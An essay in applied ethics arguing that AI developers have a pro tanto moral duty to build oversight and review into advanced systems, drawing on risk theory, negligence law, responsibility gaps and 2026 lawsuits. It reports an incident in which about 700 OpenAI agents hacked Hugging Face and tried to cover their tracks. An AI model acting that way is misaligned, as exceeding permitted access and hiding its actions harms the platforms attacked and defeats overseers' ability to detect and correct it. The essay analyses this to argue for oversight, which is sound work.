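# Whether AI developers have a moral obligation to build oversight and review into advanced systems

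## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can watch what an AI system does and stop or correct it. Review, a related practice, lets people examine and challenge the system's results. Many companies, legislators and professional bodies endorse both. One question in applied ethics is whether the organisations that build the most capable systems have a moral obligation to make oversight and review possible, even where no law requires it.

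Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI agent to handle applications for rent support. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, with little supervision of each step. This one opens the applicant's tenancy papers, looks up income records, requests missing documents, and approves or refuses the payment. One day it mistakes a one-off bonus on a pay slip for regular monthly pay and refuses a tenant who qualifies.

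People could catch that mistake at four points. Before release, the company that built the agent could test it on made-up applications, some with irregular pay slips, and count the errors. While the agent works, an official could review the pending refusals, hold the doubtful ones, and halt the agent if several look odd. Afterwards, an inspector could use the records to trace what the agent took from each document, and perhaps find the same misreading in forty other files. The tenant could also appeal to a person with the authority to reverse the refusal, and show that the bonus came only once.

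The housing office can arrange much of this itself, including employing the official and opening an appeals desk. It has far less control over whether the agent stops cleanly halfway through a task, or whether the log accurately records how the agent arrived at a refusal, because those depend on how the company trained and packaged the system.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the checks can fail. A swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so days before OpenAI connected the activity to its internal testing.

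### Terms

A developer is the organisation that trains an AI system and decides on its design and release, together with the people who act for that organisation. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system, such as the housing office, a hospital or an employer. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when it ran its own agents. "Advanced" has no precise definition, but the argument concerns systems capable of serious harm, especially AI agents.

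Oversight means supervising a system in use, by people who can understand what it does and change or stop it. The official at the queue of refusals exercises oversight. Review means examining a system or its decisions before release or after the event. It includes the developer's tests, the inspector's reading of the logs and the tenant's appeal.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) define these terms differently in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for governance and for whatever happens after the event. Their "oversight" therefore includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), the inspection of logs and the right of appeal, which are forms of review under the definitions above. This difference in labels matters less than their point that oversight meant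 to prevent harm always needs control. For example, an official who sees a wrongful refusal coming cannot prevent it without some means of holding it back.

People can also control a system without watching it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injector, which works too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers keep it safe by fixing its limits in advance, which they can do because they know the system and the situations it will meet. Nobody can list in advance every situation that an agent will meet when it reads letters and pay slips of every sort, so a person has to judge the cases the rules don't cover as they arise.

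Audit is narrower than review. An auditor examines a system against a stated standard, has some independence from the people who built or run it, and issues a finding. A developer's private test before release is review but not an audit. At a Harvard panel reported by Simon (2026) in *Who’s in charge here?*, Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said that an evaluation without validation or an audit is "just a marketing stunt". Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned on the same panel against the opposite mistake of licensing a short list of evaluators and shutting out everyone else, since members of the public may report faults that experts never thought to look for. An auditor also has to be able to recognise a fault. Manheim and Homewood observe that a second look can make up for a lapse of attention, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to see what went wrong.

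Three phrases describe a person's role while a system is running. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and can withdraw it from use, but they do not follow its individual actions. Some governance documents use "over" for what most engineers call "on".

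In moral philosophy, a pro tanto obligation is a real obligation that stronger considerations can outweigh. Someone who misses a promised lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but the promise still counted, and the friend is entitled to an explanation. Similarly, the designer of an agent that dispatches ambulances might rightly leave out human approval of each call if the delay would lead to deaths. Saving a week of engineering time would be a much weaker reason to leave it out.

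Prospective responsibility is a duty, held in advance, to guard against a type of harm. Retrospective responsibility is being rightly called to account after a harm has happened. A lifeguard on duty has prospective responsibility for the swimmers, and may face retrospective responsibility at an inquest if one drowns. A developer that skips its tests has failed in its prospective responsibility even if nobody is hurt, and one that takes every reasonable care may still see its system injure someone. An obligation to build oversight and review is prospective, though some of what it requires, such as reliable logs, is meant to help people settle retrospective questions later.

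Neither kind of responsibility depends on a statute. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford sold although it routinely failed rear-end collision tests. When the Pinto went on sale in 1970, no American federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, and none did until the 1977 models. It would be strange to conclude that Ford owed its customers no protection from fires from such leaks before then. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer in a country with nothing like the European Union's AI Act. Law can still settle details that morality leaves vague, such as how long a company must keep its logs, and it can punish violations.

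### The argument

The website Ethics Unwrapped says that architects and aircraft engineers have a moral obligation to protect people from harm, and that "naturally" those who design and sell AI models do too. The philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, whom the site quotes, ask for even more care from AI developers than from other designers, because people hand decisions over to the technology and often cannot predict what it will decide. This attractive analogy depends on several separate claims, each of which could be false. The full argument is as follows.

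1. A developer that releases an advanced AI system exposes other people to a risk of serious harm.
2. Whoever exposes others to such a risk must take effective precautions, where their cost is proportionate to the risk.
3. Some mechanisms of oversight and review are ones that only the developer can build.
4. These mechanisms reduce harm.
5. Their cost is proportionate.
6. What others do, including competitors who neglect precautions and customers who do not want them, does not cancel the duty.

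Therefore developers have a pro tanto obligation to build these mechanisms into advanced systems.

The duty of precaution and the claim about other people's conduct are moral premises that no experiment could settle. The other premises are largely factual, though "proportionate" involves a moral judgment, and they may hold for some systems but not others. If officials who check an agent's refusals caught almost none of the wrong ones, the case for that check would fail, however strong the duty of precaution. The developer would still owe the tenants some other form of protection.

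The wording of the first premise affects how much the argument proves. The premise refers to releasing a system, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of internal testing. The risk comes from running a system where it can reach other people, and release is only the most common way of doing that. The premise should therefore be read as covering any system run where it can reach other people.

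The second premise requires effective precautions, but not oversight and review in particular. A developer might protect tenants better, and more cheaply, by letting the agent gather the papers but not refuse anyone. It might also decide not to release the agent at all. The conclusion is therefore conditional. A developer that releases a system with dangerous powers must build in the means to oversee and review it, unless some other precaution protects people as well. For the same reason, the fourth premise concerns only the harm that other safeguards fail to prevent, since a monitor that catches only problems already removed by earlier testing adds cost without adding protection.

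Two further arguments reach much the same conclusion without relying on the prevention of harm. The first starts from answerability, which means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one is to blame. If a developer owes people an explanation when its system injures them, it must build the system so that an explanation is possible. The second starts from the claims of the people whom a system judges. The tenant may be entitled to reasons for the refusal and a chance to contest it, even if appeals hardly lower the overall rate of error. Both arguments support review more strongly than live oversight. They matter most where the evidence for harm reduction is weak, because preventing harm would then be little reason to require logs and appeals.

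### From Wiener to the professional codes

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this worry in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in May 1960. He argued that people may lose command of a machine even if they built it and can understand it. Wiener granted that they may understand it sooner or later, but machines work much faster than human thought, so understanding may come only after the damage is done. He concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

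In the terms defined above, Wiener saw that live oversight can fail because a machine acts too fast, and that safety then depends on review before release. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in the same journal that September. Samuel denied that a machine has any will of its own and attributed its apparent intentions to its programmer. His argument has some force against fears of rebellious machines, but it does not excuse developers, because it places responsibility with the people who make the program.

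Professional bodies turned such concerns into rules of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, adopted its first guidelines in 1966. Its current code, from 2018, calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires developers either to reassess the system frequently while it is in use or not to deploy it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) commits its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Under the two bodies' joint 1999 code, software engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe.

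These codes come close to the premise about precaution, and they predate the current race among AI companies, so they weren't a reaction to it. But they apply only to individual members, not to companies, and the heaviest penalty a society can usually impose is expulsion.

### What companies and campaigners now profess

By late 2026 some of the largest developers had published their own commitments. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that its models increasingly need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and that they should exercise it while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), lists among the additions a principle that the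 models cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes three layers of authority over the models: OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, "developers" direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. These "developers" are businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and would often count as deployers in the sense defined above. The revision may not have changed much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that in many of the new examples several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples give little guidance for hard cases.

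On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house models. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, BNN Bloomberg reported. The last rule addresses the worry that an agent may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and planned to use the code in training afterward. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot".

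Both documents mainly describe how a model should behave. A model that accepts being stopped is one part of oversight, but oversight also requires someone who is watching the model and has a working way to stop it.

Campaigners address the companies directly. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which activists also circulate under the slogan "No Reckless AI", demands that human operators be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and that companies build no system able to resist shutdown, replicate itself or improve itself autonomously. Where it is doubtful that a highly autonomous system can be controlled, the declaration calls for review before development and for independent oversight with real authority to prohibit and override. That review would come earlier than any of the four checks in the housing office, before there is an agent to test. The declaration also says that when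 a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why and who is responsible, and that developers and deployers should be legally liable for inadequate safety controls.

The declaration's supporters are unusually varied. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the AI risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, lists trade unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among them. The release also reports a poll in which 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI.

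Developers may say they have a duty without actually having one. A company may publish principles to reassure customers or to forestall regulation, and a broad coalition can be wrong. Public commitments do have some moral force, because people who rely on them have a complaint if the company drops them. A developer that has said its models will accept shutdown will also struggle to argue that this is an unreasonable demand. But these commitments bind only the companies that made them. If a developer that has promised nothing has the same obligation, it must be because of what its systems can do to other people.

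## Why exposing others to risk creates a duty of precaution

An advanced AI system harms nobody most of the time. The housing office's agent may decide thousands of applications correctly before it misreads the tenant's bonus. Its developer could have known that the agent would sometimes misread a pay slip, though not whose. By releasing the agent, the developer exposed every applicant to a risk of harm, and philosophers disagree about when imposing such a risk is wrong.

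Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an unwanted event by its severity. But people rarely know exact probabilities outside games with dice and coins, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). The argument's first premise, that developers expose others to a risk of serious harm, does not depend on exact probabilities. Someone who has checked a revolver and found it empty can still reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Hansson argues that when so much is at stake, it makes sense to act on signs of danger that fall short of scientific proof. Those signs are already strong for agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The argument does not apply to a program that only sorts holiday photographs, because the premise is false in that case.

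A clean safety record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because some harms are hard to detect. Hansson imagines two chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase that no study of a thousand people could distinguish from chance. If an AI agent raised a housing office's rate of wrongful refusals from 10 to 10.5 per cent, the increase would be just as hard to detect.

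Nor does a lucky outcome excuse a developer that skipped its tests, since the duty depends on what it could have known beforehand.

### Expected loss and the Hand formula

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. When the results are uncertain, most consequentialists multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products to get the act's expected value. On this view, a developer must take a precaution if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the burden it imposes, and may otherwise leave it out.

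The method works well for frequent accidents. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Over so many accidents, chance effects roughly cancel out, so the rule actually saves about 100 lives a year. A developer whose system has millions of users is in a similar position with common errors.

American negligence law has its own version of this duty. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand decided that the barge should have had an attendant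 during daylight working hours, a precaution that was itself a form of human oversight.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the part of the expected loss that it prevents. Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times a year, and it causes one serious harm per 100,000 uses, or 100 harms a year. If each harm amounts to a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is $20 million a year. A review process would cost $4 million a year.

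| Share of harms the review prevents | Harms prevented a year | Loss prevented | Cost | Does the developer owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | $12 million | $4 million | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | $4 million | $4 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 10 | $2 million | $4 million | No |

Whether a $4 million review process is obligatory depends on how well it works, which only testing can establish, and on the price put on each harm. At $400,000 per harm, a review that prevents only 10 per cent of harms would break even. The burden of review also includes any benefits people lose while a release is delayed.

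Adding up expected harms and benefits leaves out who gains and who suffers. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so a manager who minimises expected deaths must send in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Adding up harms and benefits in the same way would let a developer justify serious harm to a few tenants by small savings for a great many taxpayers.

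### Rights against risk

One alternative starts from the rights of the person at risk. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing a slight probability of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If so, nobody may drive through a town or release an AI agent. If not, there must be some probability below which imposing the risk is not a violation. Nozick saw no principled place to put that limit, since the rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond philosophical sketches.

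Hansson still holds that people have a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm, but only a pro tanto right, which other considerations can override. The developer must therefore justify exposing people to a risk. If it could have removed the risk cheaply and chose not to, it will struggle to give the tenant a sufficient reason. But the right alone does not determine how much a developer must spend on precautions.

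### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists try to define what counts as a sufficient reason. T. M. Scanlon, the American philosopher who developed the best-known version of contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two limits on rejecting a principle. Objections must come from individuals, so many small complaints cannot add up to a large one. And nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

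Contractualists disagree about how to assess risk. Endörfer discusses people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of being badly injured by falling debris, and there are ten million of them, so about ten will be hurt. Ex ante contractualists assess each person's complaint before anyone is hurt. They discount the injury by its improbability and conclude that the complaint is too small to forbid air travel. Ex post contractualists consider the complaint of whoever will be hit, whose severe injury outweighs any traveller's convenience, so without compensation they would have to ban flying.

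Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) presents his main example, in which a million children have a deadly virus. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Frick would choose the second because a doctor could truthfully tell each child that it was the better bet for them.

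Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. Suppose another vaccine is certain to fail 1,000 children with a particular gene. If the doctors know which children they are, Frick forbids it, since those children have no chance. If the doctors have lost the test results, every child again appears to have a 99.9 per cent chance, and Frick must allow it. Rüger cannot see why losing the names should make the vaccine acceptable. If it did, developers might weaken people's complaints by not finding out whom their systems harm. Frick's defence applies where identifying the victims would cost too much, so it does not help a developer that could find them with an inexpensive test.

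Contractualists can disagree with Hand in the invented example. The review that prevents 10 per cent of harms costs 40 cents per use and prevents 20 cents of expected loss per use. If everyone pays the same and runs the same risk, an ex ante contractualist agrees with Hand that the review is not worth it. But if all 100 harms fall on applicants with irregular pay slips, who account for one use in 1,000, each of those 10,000 applicants has a one in 100 chance of serious harm. The review lowers that chance by one in 1,000, which is worth $200 to each of them, and costs everyone else 40 cents. The total costs and benefits are unchanged, so the developer still does not owe the review under the Hand formula. An ex ante contractualist would now require it, or perhaps a cheaper review of those 10,000 files alone.

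Ex post contractualists would require far more precaution. If each person used the system once, a $1 billion review that prevented a single serious injury would cost $100 per person, a much smaller burden than the injury. Yet few people would accept that a developer must spend $1 billion to prevent a $200,000 loss. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma in which the ex post view makes most public policy hard to justify, while the ex ante view is hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis.

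Endörfer argues that ex post contractualists can permit a risky practice if its victims receive nearly full compensation. Ex ante contractualists have trouble explaining why victims should get it, because to someone with a one in a million chance of a $500,000 injury, 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as full payment afterwards. Yet it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost his arm that the 50 cents settled the matter. An AI developer can compensate the right people only if it can find out whom its system harmed, which requires reliable records. But money cannot compensate the dead, so it cannot replace precautions against fatal harm.

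### Risk as a fair exchange

Hansson's own proposal starts from the fact that people exchange risks. It permits exposing someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He reaches this rule by correcting simpler ones. A rule that allowed any risk outweighed by a greater benefit would let society exploit one person for the sake of others. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would stop almost all traffic, since most drivers do nothing for the pedestrians they pass. Drivers can justify their risks to one another because each gains from the same permission. Hansson extends this reasoning to exchanges of different kinds of risk, so that someone who lives near one factory may benefit from goods made at another. He adds the requirement of fairness because a class of workers could face great danger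 and still be slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Under this rule, the housing office and its developer would have to show that tenants benefit from the agent, perhaps through faster decisions, and get a fair share of the gains. An office that kept all the savings and left tenants with the errors would fail this test, however much it saved. A working appeals process could help an office pass.

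Hansson does not say how broadly to define the practice, which weakens the rule. If the practice covers the whole economy, a developer can argue that nearly everyone benefits from AI somehow, but if it covers only a single product, anyone who doesn't use that product could block it. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and it does not specify how much to spend on precautions. The Hand formula is more useful as a minimum, because under any of these theories a developer would find it hard to defend skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer owes more than the minimum when the risk falls mainly on people who gain little.

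### A small chance of mass death

Even that minimum is hard to apply to extreme risks. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a system has a one in a million chance each year of killing ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. At $10 million per life, precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to $100 million a year. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the figure rises to $10 billion, and if it is one in a billion, it falls to $100,000. No accident statistics exist to show which probability is right. Hansson adds that the seat belt argument fails here, because after a nuclear war or comparable catastrophe there are no later years in which outcomes could average out.

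Contractualists have a different difficulty, because they don't allow complaints to be added together. When the risk is spread over eight billion people, each person's share is about one in 800 million a year, which is grounds for only a very small complaint. Ex post contractualism may not help, since Endörfer notes that its supporters may also discount harms too improbable to be foreseeable. Consequentialists have an advantage here because they add up the risks to everyone.

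A developer cannot dismiss precautions against catastrophe by citing one low estimate of the risk. The developer should consider the full range of credible estimates and give particular weight to measures that still work if the low estimate is wrong, such as a reliable way to stop the system.

### Ordinary risks, consent and foresight

Every activity imposes risk, as defenders of developers sometimes point out, so there can be no absolute right against it. But people may drive only if their brakes work. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, similarly defends air travel on condition that airlines take due care and injured people can claim compensation. Drivers also expose each other to roughly the same danger, whereas a tenant poses no comparable risk to an AI company, so the company cannot justify the risk it imposes as mutual.

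Consent does more to reduce the duty, at least towards some users. A programmer who understands an agent's faults and lets it edit her own files has accepted a risk for her own benefit. Neither the tenant nor Hugging Face agreed to anything. Consent also requires information, and several American states now allege that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*. Society can't require consent from everyone at risk because, as Hansson observes, each person could then veto everyone else's driving and heating. Asking what hypothetical people would agree to doesn't solve the problem, because philosophers disagree about how cautious those people would be.

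The third objection is that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, answer that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not foresee it. They imagine a machine, known only to its maker, that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in 50.17 seconds. That person is not to blame for the death because they could not have foreseen it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the harm, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land.

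AI developers usually know more than the breather and less than the rock thrower. They may not be able to predict an agent's next action, but they can foresee that an agent with hacking skills and network access might break into something. Uncertainty about the details is a reason to monitor the agent. Trusilo and Danks, writing about civilian AI used in armed conflict, accept that developers can reduce their responsibility by testing capabilities from several perspectives, marking models so that people can trace them, and monitoring for dangerous uses. If a harm was unforeseeable despite these efforts, the objection succeeds and the developer is not to blame.

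OpenAI has made a version of this objection in court. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The duty to warn is also at issue in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI's reply concerns one man's plan, so it leaves open whether the company should have foreseen that some users would seek help with violence, and what it should have done about them.

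### How American negligence law is testing the duty

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that AI makes it hard to assess whether a breach occurred. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, doctors cannot check its findings by eye. A rule that only required human review would then add a burden and prevent little harm.

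Htin proposes three duties instead. Deployers would have to design the human role around what people can do, and train staff to handle the system's failures. Developers would have to show that the system is robust and that people can oversee it. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could prove that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor systems after release and report failures to a central database, so that a fault recorded once becomes foreseeable to everyone. Htin assigns much of the work to developers because making a system easier to interpret once costs less than having all their customers cope with an opaque one.

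The proposal gives courts something to check, but a developer could follow a standard carefully and still have a review that catches only 10 per cent of harms, so courts would also need evidence of how well the precautions worked.

The best-known recent suits test a different duty, since their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced the separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI rushed releases without enough safety testing. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded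 that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

These suits rest on consumer protection laws, as Phillips (2026) explains in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas brought a similar case that month. A company can exaggerate its safety even if it takes great care, and it can be careless without promising anything. A win on deception would therefore show that OpenAI misled people, but not that it took too few precautions.

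Other cases directly concern whether a developer took enough care. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, Florida sued the company in June, and two of its ten counts are for negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three private suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of developing models that could put the public at risk. That case may show whether a developer is legally responsible for a danger that arises in its own tests before release.

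The rulings reported so far concern procedure and temporary measures, not whether OpenAI breached a duty of care. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that another judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. In San Francisco, a woman sued OpenAI for negligence and failure to warn, among other claims. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. In April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to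 Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge required this precaution before anyone had proved fault, though only for one account and for a few weeks.

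## Why someone must be able to answer for what a system does

A duty of precaution offers little to people whom a careful developer harms anyway. Suppose the company that built the housing office's agent tested it on thousands of irregular pay slips, corrected most of the errors and warned the office about the rest. The agent then misreads a bonus and refuses a tenant who qualifies. A court might find that nobody was negligent. The tenant could still reasonably ask why she lost her payment, and it would not be enough to tell her that nobody knows. The argument from answerability starts from her demand for an explanation.

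### How a machine can leave nobody responsible

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias applied these conditions to machines that learn.

With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible for harm. If someone lights a candle in the normal way and burns down her house, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. Matthias thinks of an operating manual as transferring control from the maker to the user, because it describes what the machine will do and so lets the user decide how to use it.

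Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that keeps adapting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. The lift learns by trial and error, so even a better programmer could not have prevented all its errors. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be justly held responsible for it.

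Having a human check every output would not help in some of the cases Matthias considered, such as a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies from rural areas without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws to deal with the gap in responsibility.

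The housing office's agent raises a similar problem even if it stops learning before its release. Its developer trained it on examples instead of writing its rules line by line, so nobody can tell by inspecting the program how it will treat a given pay slip.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, came to the harsher conclusion that there may be nobody to hold responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to try for what the aircraft did. The programmers may have warned the army of the danger, and they built a system meant to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The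 commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow sees this as a reason not to use the weapons at all. He argues that a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were, and an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". If the army blames the commander just to have someone to name, it wrongs the commander.

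Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects armies to drop this requirement, because battles are becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. The official who approves the housing agent's refusals is in much the same position if she sees only the agent's own summary of the tenant's papers.

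### Whether the gap is real

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody always chose to use the unpredictable machine. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers existing weapons, but he thinks it fails for weapons that really choose their own targets.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that no current AI system makes choices in the sense that would relieve its makers of responsibility. When engineers call a system autonomous, they mean that it works without step-by-step instructions. Kant used the word for a rational being's capacity to govern itself by moral principles it has endorsed. Medsker and Virmani argue that companies benefit from confusing the two meanings. If a company blames a deleted database on an agent's "autonomous"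 behaviour, it draws attention away from the people who trained the agent, set its permissions and authorised its use.

They are right that people made those choices, but people can choose carefully and still be unlucky. Matthias allowed, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, even if it is not responsible for what the lift did. The gap is therefore narrower than he and Sparrow suggest. In most real cases somebody ignored a foreseeable danger, and ordinary blame applies. The gap remains in cases like the tenant's, where everyone took reasonable care.

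In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Victims would then at least know whom to hold responsible. But a general doesn't come to deserve blame by volunteering for it, and he may know no more than the victims' relatives about why the aircraft attacked. A compensation fund has the same limitation, since it could pay every tenant whom an AI agent wrongly refused even if nobody could explain any of the refusals.

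The dispute over whether there is a responsibility gap matters less for developers than it first appears. If there is no gap because people made the decisions that led to the harm, others need a way to trace those decisions. Even if there is a gap, victims want to know what happened, and only someone with access to the system's workings can tell them.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons responded to these worries by demanding "meaningful human control". Many governments adopted the phrase, but it gave engineers little idea of what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define the term. They point out that a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in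 which control over an action depends on responding to reasons, and derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

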